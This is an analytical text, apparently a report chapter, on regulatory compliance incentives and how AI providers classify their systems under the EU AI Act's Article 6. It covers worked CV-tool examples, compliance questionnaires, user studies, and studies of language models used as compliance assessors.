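The model leaves out several reasons to comply. A firm that loses must usually still meet the stricter requirements, although in the €40,000 example this only lowers the 4% threshold to about 3.8%. Lawsuits from people the system harmed, a forced withdrawal from the market or the loss of a large customer could matter much more. Managers may also obey because they think they should. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) lists managers' commitment to obeying the law among the influences that earlier research had identified, alongside fear of punishment and of public reaction.

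If firms behaved only as the model describes, they would rarely do more than a rule required. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, examined 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, an industry with thin profits and a history of serious pollution. They conducted about 70 interviews, mostly with managers, regulators and activists. On average, the mills released only 37% of the amount their permits allowed for the two main water pollutants.

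Mills built in a margin of safety partly to protect themselves, so that a breakdown would not put them over the limit. An AI provider unsure how to classify a borderline system could treat it as high-risk for the same reason.

Mills also needed their neighbours' tolerance, which managers called a "social licence". One mill spent $13 million on odour control that no law required, and complaints fell from over 300 a year to about 50. Because European buyers were worried about dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching, a mill whose pulp went into nappies cut its chlorine-related pollution further than any other American mill in the sample.

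These pressures depended on people being able to notice the harm and act on it. Two mills in the same American state were subject to the same laws. The cleaner one stood on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. The dirtier one was the main employer in a remote company town, although its owner seems to have had more money. The researchers could not measure social pressure directly and had picked three of the mills for their good reputations, so the study is better evidence of why mills over-complied than of how often firms do so. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small manufacturers, found that social pressure was generally weak and that ordinary regulation remained essential.

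Vendors of tools that rank CVs probably face little pressure from applicants to meet a stricter standard, because applicants cannot tell when a ranking is bad. A large employer worried about discrimination claims might still insist on the stricter standard.

Over-compliance can also be a bad investment. The paper company Champion spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated pollution well below what regulators eventually required. Pulp prices then fell, and Champion sold the mill in 1999. AI providers that paid early to meet the AI Act's original deadline for listed uses took a similar risk, and the EU then postponed that deadline.

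### How separate choices change the odds for everyone

Creative compliance differs from legal endogeneity, Edelman's theory in which the meaning of a rule itself changes. A firm that practices creative compliance usually takes the rule's meaning as given and designs around it to fall just outside its scope.

Many such designs can still start that change. Suppose a provider faces the €40,000 compliance cost and €1 million fine in a country where authorities inspect one system in ten. If the probability q that an inspector would reject the favourable reading is 0.5, the expected sanction is €50,000 and the provider does better to comply. But if other firms adopt the reading openly and nobody objects, an inspector may hesitate to tell a whole industry that it is wrong. If q falls to 0.25, the expected sanction is €25,000 and the provider does better to adopt the reading too, which makes it still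 more common. This can begin, as McBarnet observed, when firms treat a regulator's failure to challenge a practice as endorsement and build on it.

A firm that keeps a practice secret cannot defend it as industry custom. Lehman hid Repo 105, and by late 2007 its staff believed that no rival still used anything similar, so the bank had no custom to point to when the deals came to light. Well-known companies, by contrast, routinely used orphan subsidiaries, and a court case gave them an official-looking defence. In 1981 the directors of the food company Argyll included in their group accounts a company that they said they effectively controlled but had not yet fully acquired. Prosecutors won a conviction, and the Department of Trade then stressed that companies must follow the legal definitions strictly. Advisers used both the case and the statement to argue that a parent had to leave out any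 company that fell outside the definition of a subsidiary, even one it had designed to fall outside it.

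## How a provider classifies its own system under the EU AI Act

A provider's room to choose a favourable category under the AI Act depends mainly on Article 6 and how the Commission interprets it. The provider asks, in order, whether its product is an AI system, whether it is a safety component of a regulated product, whether its intended purpose appears in Annex III, whether one of four conditions exempts it, and whether it profiles people, which rules out the exemption. The provider must answer these questions before it puts the system on the market, so the answers depend on what the system is meant to do.

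These steps apply differently to the software company's two CV tools. The *organiser* files CV data in a searchable database, and the *ranker* scores applicants.

### Whether the product is an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system doesn't have to adapt after release. Both CV tools almost certainly qualify, because each has to infer from free text which words are a job title and which are a degree.

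Some simpler hiring software may fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. For example, a program might apply a recruiter's rule to discard every application without a driving licence. That program arguably infers nothing, in which case the Act does not cover it, even though it rejects people outright while a ranking program only puts them in order. The definition depends on how the software works, regardless of how much harm it can do. The Commission has published separate guidelines on the definition, and providers with borderline products have a strong reason to read them closely, because a program outside the definition cannot be high-risk.

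### What counts as the intended purpose

Most of the remaining steps depend on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission limits the provider's freedom to define that purpose by reading all of these materials together. A limit on use has to be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes. If the organiser's terms of service forbid ranking applicants, but the demonstration on the company's website shows a recruiter picking the "top 5", the prohibition does not keep the tool out of the high-risk category.

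The Commission applies the same approach to products with many uses. Unless a provider's materials consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including them, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A document assistant sold "for any business task" could therefore count as intended for recruitment, even if the provider never mentions it. This could make a lot of general office software high-risk. A provider could object that the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use *outside* the intended purpose, so a use can't fall within that purpose just because it is foreseeable. The Commission would presumably reply that advertising a product for every task makes every task part of its intended purpose. The guidelines are not binding, so a court may have to choose between these readings.

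Customers can also change a system's purpose. An employer that buys the organiser and reconfigures it to score applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, the original company must then give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A single sentence can be enough to meet that condition, but it would not protect a company whose own marketing promotes the high-risk use.

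### Whether it is a safety component

Article 6(1) deals with AI in regulated products, such as the surgical robots mentioned earlier. A system is high-risk under this rule if it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. Neither CV tool is part of a regulated product, so Article 6(1) does not make either one high-risk.

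For a maker of surgical robots, the decision depends on the definition of a safety component, which the July 2026 amendment clarified. A component can now qualify in two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property.

The exclusion mentioned earlier, for software used only for non-safety purposes such as user assistance, performance or efficiency, does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. Software that makes the robot's arm move more smoothly is a safety component if a malfunction could drive the arm into the patient, even if the manufacturer describes it as performance optimisation. Software that remembers each surgeon's preferred screen layout is probably not a safety component.

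The statement that the provider determines the purpose appears in recital 7, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, and concerns only the purpose test. A provider can therefore avoid the category through its description of the purpose only when a failure would not be dangerous, and in those cases the lower category is often the right one. Providers and authorities are more likely to disagree about how directly a failure must lead to harm. A program that schedules the robot's maintenance looks like a tool for efficiency, but a missed service could cause an accident months later. The definition does not settle such cases, and the provider decides them first.

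Two other changes narrow this category. A product that needs an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the condition. The amendment moved machinery out of the main regime, so AI in machines will follow requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028.

A high-risk AI system does not always need an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. They can still do this for a product containing high-risk AI, provided they also apply harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

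### Whether the purpose is on the list

Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission interprets recruitment broadly in its draft, from the first search for candidates until the employer has hired someone. Annex III therefore covers both CV tools. A recruiter's right to overrule the ranker makes no difference at this step, because human review does not change what the tool is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't also use it to argue that a system isn't high-risk.

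A tool's classification can depend more on who the customer is than on the technology. The Commission leaves a tool off the high-risk list if it helps jobseekers tailor their CVs to a vacancy or ranks vacancies for them, because the jobseeker controls the tool and the employer never sees its output. The software company could probably build such a product with much of the ranker's matching software. If the company also sold the results to the employer, the product would be high-risk.

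A provider whose system is on the list but exempt has to document its reasoning and register the system, while a provider whose system is off the list need not do either. The draft does not separate the two cases very clearly. It suggests that software that only displays applicants' unaltered employment history may be off the list, but it treats converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as listed work that may qualify for an exemption. The organiser does something close to both. If the company decided that its tool was off the list, there would be no entry in the EU database to prompt an authority to ask why.

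In October 2026, the European Commission's overview of the AI Act still gave "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of high-risk AI, without mentioning that some of this software may be exempt. A small provider that relied on the overview might apply the strict requirements to a tool that does not need them.

### Whether one of the four conditions exempts it

A provider can exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The table shows how these conditions could apply to recruitment. The Commission gives no recruitment example for completed human work, so the one in the table adapts its general example.

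| Condition | Task that could qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register and reporting "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Scoring or ranking the applicants |
| (b) Improving the result of completed human work | Pointing out contradictions in a recruiter's finished report | Proposing a substantially different conclusion |
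| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing earlier hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data | Proposing outcomes for current applicants |
| (d) Preparatory task | Extracting CV data into a searchable database | Recommending or evaluating a particular applicant |

The Commission says that providers must read these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also says that a system that meets one condition needs no separate assessment of whether it is harmful, so an exempt tool may still carry some risk. If the organiser misread foreign degrees and left them out of the database, recruiters searching by degree would miss qualified people, but this alone would not show that the tool had failed the condition. The provider should still interpret each condition in light of the general requirement that the system must not materially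 influence the decision. A provider who knew about the missing degrees would find it harder to argue that the tool met this requirement.

The procedural and preparatory conditions overlap. A preparatory task has to come before the assessment of applicants begins, while a narrow procedural task can take place during it. The Commission seems to have confused them in its organiser example, which it calls a narrow procedural task while citing point (d), the preparatory condition. The distinction matters a little because the provider has to name its condition when it registers. The company could reasonably name both.

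Small changes in design can remove the exemption. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the required skills and qualifications and the tool only turns them into text. If the tool decides which qualifications to require, it is high-risk because it influences who can get the job, even though both versions could produce identical advertisements.

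The next table starts from the exempt organiser and changes one thing at a time. The Commission directly discusses the standard degree categories and the suitability score. The other results follow from its general rules.

| Change to the organiser | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It converts degrees into standard categories without weighting them | Exempt | It describes applications without judging them |
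| It adds a suitability score for each applicant | High-risk | It evaluates applicants |
| It adds the score, and a recruiter must approve every shortlist | High-risk | The recruiter's approval does not change the tool's task |
| It passes its data to the company's ranking module | High-risk as a combined system | The parts jointly influence decisions about applicants |
| The software stays the same, but the sales page promises to "find your strongest candidates" | Probably high-risk | Sales material helps define the intended purpose |

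Passing data to another module is probably the most common of these changes, because companies usually sell recruitment software in connected parts. The Commission lets a procedural part keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed into the outputs that influence a person's case. Even if the organiser is exempt when sold alone, it could lose the exemption when the company sells it as the first stage of the ranker.

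The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions. An agent might read incoming emails, file the CVs, check them against the vacancy and propose interview times. Together these steps decide who gets an interview, even though filing and scheduling look clerical on their own.

It is less clear what happens when an employer connects the organiser to a ranking tool from another company. The two companies may not have intended the combination, and the employer may not realise that it has built something new. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible when several firms contribute to a system.

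### Whether it profiles people

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its purpose is on the list, even when it meets one of the four conditions. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. An AI tool that handles CVs processes personal data automatically, so it counts as profiling if it evaluates the people described in them.

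According to the Commission, an evaluation always includes some prediction, assessment or judgement. Classifying people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. An organiser that records "warehouse supervisor, 2015–2019" is therefore reporting a fact, but adding "strong leader" or "likely to leave within a year" would be profiling. A label such as "mid-level", which the tool infers from somebody's job titles, falls in between. Whether it counts as profiling depends on the purpose of the classification, which again gives weight to the provider's account. The ranker would probably count as profiling, since it judges how well each applicant fits a job.

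The profiling rule covers anyone the system evaluates, including recruiters. The Commission describes a tool that compares current hiring decisions with past ones to find inconsistencies. This could qualify for the exemption as pattern detection, but the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters conducting the interviews, so it cannot be exempt.

Whether an AI system for job advertising is high-risk depends on how it targets advertisements. If it places a vacancy for nurses on a nursing website, where any visitor can see it, its purpose is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If it uses profiling to choose who sees the advertisement, it is always high-risk. If it targets people without profiling them, it is still high-risk when it meaningfully affects their access to jobs or could lead to discrimination. A provider can therefore avoid the high-risk classification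 by designing the system to choose web pages instead of people.

### What the provider has to write down and register

The software company can sell the ranker only after meeting the strict requirements. For the organiser, the company mainly has to document its assessment before sale and register the tool. The duty to document the assessment starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for Annex III systems.

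In its draft, the Commission says the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, why that purpose is on the list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The company could write this in a page or two, and the Commission does not ask for test results. A provider could explain that its CV organiser only makes CVs searchable, and never check whether recruiters read only the first few results. If they do, the search function would have much the same effect as a ranking.

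The July 2026 amendment left the duty to register in place but reduced the information that providers must enter. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows the list as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider of an exempt system still enters:

- its own name and contact details, and those of any representative
- the system's trade name
- a description of its intended purpose
- the condition or conditions under which it claims the exemption
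- whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled

The amendment deleted two points from this list, including point 7, a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. The organiser's entry could now state that the tool extracts information from CVs into a searchable database, that it is exempt under Article 6(3)(d) and that it is on the market. A reader would learn which condition the company relied on but not why it thinks searching the database does not influence hiring.

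The legislators wanted to reduce costs and make registration more proportionate, and they noted that the provider must still keep the full assessment. But the saving is probably small, because a provider that has written the full assessment could summarise it in a paragraph. The change mostly affects people who cannot demand the assessment, including researchers, journalists, rejected applicants and employers deciding whether to buy the tool. The Commission encourages employers to check the database before buying, but they will now find the provider's claim there without the reasons for it.

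With a public summary, providers might have copied each other's wording, which could have come to look like the accepted test. Deleting the summary makes such copying harder, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if providers privately adopt the same doubtful reasoning. Authorities can still compare the assessments, but only if they ask for enough of them.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also see the assessments. An equality body investigating discrimination in hiring would first have to suspect the tool, but it could then ask the market surveillance authority for the documentation it needs for its work, and the authority can get it from the provider.

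### Who can correct the category

Article 80 gives market surveillance authorities the power to correct a classification. The Commission's summary mentions penalties where an authority finds that the provider misclassified the system *to circumvent* the high-risk requirements.

This suggests that an honest mistake would normally lead to an order to comply, and that a fine for the classification itself would require evidence of motive. The distinction is fair to providers who struggle with an unclear rule. It also makes the written assessment a useful defence, since a carefully argued document is good evidence that the provider meant to follow the law, even if its conclusion was wrong. In the earlier model, the document reduces the likely fine F without changing the tool. An authority could counter this by comparing the assessment with the company's sales material and with how the product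 works.

The July 2026 amendment gave some of this work to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Office alone now supervises AI built into the largest online platforms, and systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. National authorities keep some areas, including regulated products and critical infrastructure. A national authority would normally supervise the organiser if the software company built it on another firm's language model, while the AI Office would supervise a similar tool sold by the language model's own developer.

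The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to provide access to its system and explain it, and appoint outside experts. It can fine companies for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, so it may not need to prove a motive before fining a provider that never wrote an assessment. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover to make it cooperate or correct a problem. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

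The AI Office must also publish its enforcement decisions, including the companies' names and the main content. This new duty appears to cover decisions to close a case after finding no breach. If so, other providers could read why the AI Office accepted one exemption and rejected another, and compare their own tools with those decisions rather than only with industry habit. The duty does not extend to national authorities, which will probably supervise most CV tools from smaller companies.

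Member states set the detailed rules on penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. The amendment also limits fines for small mid-cap companies, which have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business, to the lower of the Act's two caps, a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover. This reduces the maximum fine a growing provider faces for misclassifying its system.

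### Tools sold before the rules apply

A provider with a high-risk system may not need a favourable classification if it sells the system early enough. The high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027 and apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the software company lawfully sells its first copy of the ranker in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version after that date without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the ranker would have to meet that deadline if the company intended it for public bodies such as city governments.

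This creates another decision that the provider makes first, because it would have to judge whether each of its frequent software updates is a significant change to the design. Correcting a spelling mistake in the interface clearly is not, but replacing the model that produces the scores could well be. The provider also has a reason to postpone improvements that would bring the ranker under the strict rules, including ones that might make it fairer. The draft classification guidelines restate the rule on older systems but do not explain which changes are significant.

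### How settled the Commission's interpretation is

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Providers designing products for 2027 therefore have to rely on a draft whose examples could still change.

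The rules that rest on the wording of the Act are the least likely to change. Article 6 itself bars systems that profile people from claiming an exemption from high-risk status, and the definition of intended purpose explicitly covers sales materials. The rules on linked systems and on general products that do not exclude high-risk uses depend much more on the Commission's interpretation and affect many companies' products, so providers had good reason to comment on them.

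The Commission can also change the four conditions through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under the European Commission's text of Article 6, it *may* add or modify a condition if concrete and reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It *must* delete a condition if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. That evidence would have to come from harmful tools that had met the condition on paper. The database will show how many providers rely on each condition, but since the July amendment the Commission will have to ask authorities or providers for the providers' reasoning.

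## What software, consultancies and certificates do to a rule

A product manager who has to classify a CV tool will often fill in an online questionnaire, ask a consultant or point to a certificate the company already holds, because that is easier than starting with Article 6 or the Commission's draft guidelines. Whoever wrote the questionnaire has already interpreted the law for the product manager. A *compliance tool* is software, a questionnaire or a template that turns legal duties into steps and records. Cookie-consent software, for example, turned European privacy law's idea of consent into a banner with buttons.

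### How a legal test becomes a questionnaire

People who build a classification tool break the legal text into questions with fixed answers and reword its definitions for readers who are not lawyers. They also decide where the tool sends users who are unsure of an answer, and attach a label to the end of each path. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, who all work for the German industrial company Siemens, printed all the questions in a tool of this kind, so outsiders can follow each step. They took the questions from Articles 5, 6 and 50 of the AI Act, and two legal experts checked them.

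Even so, the wording of nearly every question settles a point that the Act leaves open or states differently. The table applies five of the questions to the CV organiser.

| Question | Legal issue that the wording settles | Result for the organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system, meaning among other things that it "makes decisions with some autonomy"? | Whether software that decides nothing can count. The Act's definition also covers predictions and recommendations | A user might answer "no" and conclude that the Act does not apply |
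| Is it "intended to" do anything on the list of banned practices? | Whether a harmful effect is enough. The Act bans some manipulation because of its effect, whatever the aim | No effect |
| Will it "be part of" a listed use? | How closely a component must be tied to that use. The Act refers to systems "intended to be used" for it | Listed, if the user regards filing CVs as analysing applications |
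| Do one or more of the four exemption conditions apply? | Whether meeting one condition is enough | Exempt as a preparatory task |
| Does it profile people? | Where describing a person ends and evaluating one begins | Still exempt, unless the user regards an inferred label such as "mid-level" as an evaluation |

On the fourth question, the tool came close to the Commission's later draft guidelines. But it has no separate question about whether the system materially influences decisions, which the Commission wants providers to keep in mind. A user who knows that recruiters read only the first page of search results could mention this in a free-text field, but the field does not affect the label.

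The designers' defaults also matter. Users answer yes or no, or pick from a list that ends with "none of the above", but cannot answer "unsure". Choosing "none of the above" takes a system out of the high-risk category on the list of sensitive uses, but puts it in that category on the list of exemption conditions. A hesitant user who always picks this neutral-looking option would leave the high-risk category at the first list and never see the second.

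The Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025) is a free questionnaire from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. It reduces the Article 6(3) exemption to one question, whether the system poses a significant risk of harm to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The four conditions and the profiling rule appear in a hint beside the question. A provider who reads the hint should reach the same result as with the Siemens researchers' tool, but one who answers from a general impression could exempt even the ranking tool, on the grounds that the recruiter makes the final decision.

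In other places the Institute's version is stricter than the Commission's draft. Users tick one of eight broad areas, such as employment, and must follow a hint to see which uses within that area are on the list. The maker of a program that ranks vacancies for jobseekers would naturally tick "employment" and, because the program meets none of the four conditions, be told it is high-risk. The Commission's draft leaves such a program off the list.

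One of the hints gives a debatable legal opinion. Some product-safety laws let manufacturers skip an outside check if they follow harmonised standards. The Institute tells these manufacturers that they can answer "no" when asked whether an outside check is required, which removes one of the two ways their product could be classed as high-risk. It cites Article 43(3) of the Act, but that article covers how the maker of a *high-risk* product may check it. The more natural reading is therefore that the product stays high-risk and only the method of checking changes. The Institute suggests consulting a lawyer in case of doubt, but manufacturers who have been clearly told to select "no" may see no need to.

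These tools also go out of date. The Institute's July 2025 version still lists machinery among the products that can be high-risk, but legislators moved machinery out of the main regime a year later. A firm that had already classified its products and filed the result would need a reason to check again.

### What users did with the questions

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their tool on 78 employees of a company with over 100,000 staff. In the first round, 11 people each classified a real AI project while sharing their screens with at least two members of the research team. The projects included software that detects fights in train camera footage and a chatbot that answers cybersecurity questions. The researchers then improved the tool and gave it to another 67 employees, who used it alone while the software logged their clicks and the time they took.

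The observed users struggled with basic terms, starting with "AI system". "Safety component" was particularly difficult because the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define it differently, so an engineer who knows the machinery law could misclassify a product without noticing. Several people misread the list of banned practices by considering how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to the wrong category.

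Ten of the 11 later rated statements about the experience, and only half of those who gave a rating agreed that they had felt confident using the tool without help. Among the 67 who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question on whether another EU law requires an outside check of the product. To answer it reliably, a user would need to know the procedures under some 20 laws.

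The logs also recorded where people looked for help, which was mostly in the tool's own definitions and examples. The researchers judged links to the official text to be the least effective support. Only six of the 67 users clicked to get an expert's contact details, although the group rated having an expert available as the most helpful feature. Most users therefore relied on the designers' paraphrase of the Act, which makes its quality very important.

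Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how often users chose the right category. They had no expert classification of the 67 systems to compare with users' answers, and no group that worked without the tool. Their conclusion that the added support made classification more consistent is therefore based on users' reports and the researchers' notes from the observed sessions. The study also does not show whether people whose projects would benefit from a lower category answered differently from others, which is the main worry about self-classification.

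A smaller study from TU Delft, a Dutch technical university, did check answers. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) turned a draft of the Act into a tree of 20 questions. The 16 participants worked in AI-related fields, and seven had a legal background. Each participant classified four systems using only extracts from the draft, then four others with the tree. Half of the eight systems came from the draft, so their correct answers were known, and the other half were cases that earlier authors described as difficult.

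| Measure | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on clear cases | 65.6% (21 of 32) | 71.9% (23 of 32) |
| Agreement between participants on clear cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Average time per case | 95.5 seconds | 103.1 seconds |

Agreement is scored so that 1 means everyone agreed and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Statisticians usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The improvement in accuracy is two more correct answers out of 32, which could easily be luck. The fall in agreement on difficult cases also comes from a small sample, but it is worrying because those are the cases where a provider would most want a tool.

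The tree's first question probably caused some of the disagreement, because users had to judge whether the system might significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values. The draft treated a program that recognises patients' emotions as high-risk, but nearly half of the participants thought it posed no significant harm and put it in a lower category. Several participants with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited. The tree's main benefit was speed, but only for people who did not already know the draft. People who knew the draft took longer with the tree than when they relied on their own judgement.

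### Language models as assessors

Vendors are also starting to use language models to judge compliance. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how closely ten models matched legal reviewers. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including ones for hiring and dismissing staff, and told it to include violations in some of them. Three legally trained reviewers rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the Act, and the ten models then did the same.

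Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the reviewers, rating all but seven excerpts within one point of their median. OpenAI's o3 mini was much more lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts above the reviewers' median and only 2% below it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but matched the reviewers less well on every other measure.

The reviewers often disagreed with each other too. They rated one excerpt about a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. Their overall agreement was 0.651, on the same scale as in the Delft study, so even when a model reproduces the median rating, a good lawyer might dispute it.

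All ten models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. But the comparison points to a problem that better models will not remove. Providers can choose their assessor, and if models differ in leniency, they have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could rewrite their documentation until a model approves it. Every system in the benchmark was already high-risk, so the results do not show how well a model would decide whether the CV organiser is exempt.

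A model can also be wrong because it lacks relevant facts. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that software will have to take over most compliance work. It treats wrongly approving a system as a more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting one, and calls for the assessing software to receive every fact that bears on compliance. Suppose a provider gives the model its written assessment of the organiser but leaves out the sales page that promises to "find your strongest candidates". The model could reason perfectly from what it was given and still wrongly approve the exemption.

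### Legal choices inside the code

Kenneth Bamberger, an American law professor, described the general problem in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), before there were any AI laws. The article deals with the software that companies, especially in finance, buy to manage risk and meet regulations. To turn a broad legal standard into code, a programmer has to decide what to measure, where to set a threshold and what to ignore. These are partly legal decisions, but managers see only the result, which looks technical and neutral. Regulators may also rely on that result without the expertise to examine how the software produced it.

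The legal scholar Caroline Bradley thought the article essential reading after the financial crisis. In *Better (or Worse?) Risk Management Through Technology*, a review for the online law journal Jotwell, Bradley (2009) wrote that people who expected new institutions and a few changed rules to fix finance were overlooking private and obscure technologies. Such software is still spreading. In December 2026 Fortune reported that the start-up Petual had raised $25 million for AI tools that help companies comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law on company accounts. Petual says more than 50 public companies use its software (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools*).

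Vendors of AI Act software differ in how much of their reasoning they show. AiActs' sales page, *EU AI Act Compliance & Risk Assessment Tool*, advertises a rule-based program that always gives the same output for the same input. A sample report labels an HR screening tool high-risk because it screens people for employment. The reasoning shown goes straight from the list of sensitive uses to the label without considering the Article 6(3) exemption, though the full program may do so elsewhere. The sample lists 47 applicable provisions. Customers on the free plan get five provisions, and only paid plans explain the reasoning.

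Larger companies can buy AI governance platforms, which typically list a company's AI systems, record a risk level for each and store the supporting documents. AiActs says two well-known platforms, Holistic AI and Credo AI, start at €20,000 and €40,000 a year, and describes both as black boxes. It competes with them, so it is not a neutral source. But a company that has paid that much and connected the platform to its other systems is unlikely to question how its designers interpreted "preparatory task".

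A shared platform would also make legal endogeneity harder to detect. Seemingly unconnected providers who justify the exemption with the same reasoning might all be customers of one vendor, so an apparent industry view could come from a small team of developers. Researchers could check by asking which tool each provider used.

There is still a good case for these tools. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that checking one high-risk system can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, which hurts small firms most. AiActs charges about €1,200 a year for its cheapest paid plan and says a legal audit costs €10,000 to €50,000. Without a tool, a small provider might guess rather than hire a lawyer.

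Software can also repeat an assessment whenever the product changes. Marino and Lane point out that developers update AI systems so often that a manual assessment may be out of date as soon as it is done. A questionnaire built into the software company's release process could catch the update that adds a suitability score to the organiser and so ends its exemption.

A rule-based tool gives the same answer to everyone who enters the same facts, whereas two lawyers might disagree. This is useful if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, every customer with those facts makes the same mistake. A vendor that discovers the error can correct it for all of them. The tool can also store each answer with a name and a date, so an authority could compare the answers with the sales material, which it could not do with unrecorded advice given over the telephone.

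A stored record is less useful if the provider chose which record to keep. The software company can fill in a questionnaire several times, changing the description of its CV tool until the result is "exempt", and file only the last report. Schnitzer and colleagues limited each participant to one submission, but a free web form has no such limit. An authority that asked for every run, not just the final one, would learn much more about how the provider reached its category.

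### Advisers who gain from a frightening rule

Consultancies and law firms spread interpretations through client notes, training days and policy templates. A lawyer who sends the same note on the draft guidelines to fifty software companies gives them all one reading of "preparatory task". The companies may then describe that reading to their customers as normal practice, and the next lawyer to research the question will find many examples of it.

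These advisers may overstate how dangerous a law is. American courts had begun to let some dismissed employees sue on the theory that their employer had implicitly promised not to fire them without good cause, but the theory applied only in limited circumstances. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, compared the actual legal threat with how personnel managers and lawyers described it in their professional journals, and concluded that the two professions had exaggerated it.

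Both professions stood to gain, since a frightened employer buys more advice, though they didn't need to be cynical. A lawyer who fails to warn a client about a lawsuit will probably lose the client, while one who warns about a lawsuit that never comes can take credit for preventing it. Large awards to employees also make better articles than cases that employees lose.

AI Act vendors have the same incentive. At the top of its page, AiActs warns of penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of revenue. The Act reserves that maximum for banned practices, and a provider that breaches the high-risk requirements faces at most €15 million or 3% of turnover. Authorities may rarely approach either maximum. Certificate sales can depend on fear even when no law is involved. In June 2026 the compliance vendor Scytale ran billboards and an LED truck through New York's Tech Week, warning start-ups that a prospective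 customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they did not have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals*). SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over areas such as security.

Exaggerated risk can distort classification in either direction. Some providers will put a harmless product in the high-risk category or keep it off the European market. Others will pay for documents that support a low category. The legal opinion in the earlier example was worth up to €75,000 to a provider that expected a 10% chance of inspection. If an adviser persuades the provider that the chance is 20%, the same opinion is worth up to €150,000, although only the provider's belief has changed. Most advisers surely give their honest view, but those who both describe the risk and sell protection against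 it have little reason to play it down.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has shown an auditor that it has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems, keeps records and regularly reviews whether these measures are working. The certificate covers the company's management system only within a stated scope, which might be a single department or product line.

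The certificate does not establish that any particular product is accurate, fair or legal. An auditor could certify the software company without running its ranking tool on CVs and comparing the results for men and women, as bias auditors do under New York City's hiring law. The certificate also does not confirm that the organiser is exempt from the high-risk requirements. The auditor might find that the company has a procedure for classifying its products and has followed it, but the procedure could still produce the wrong category if it relies on a misleading question.

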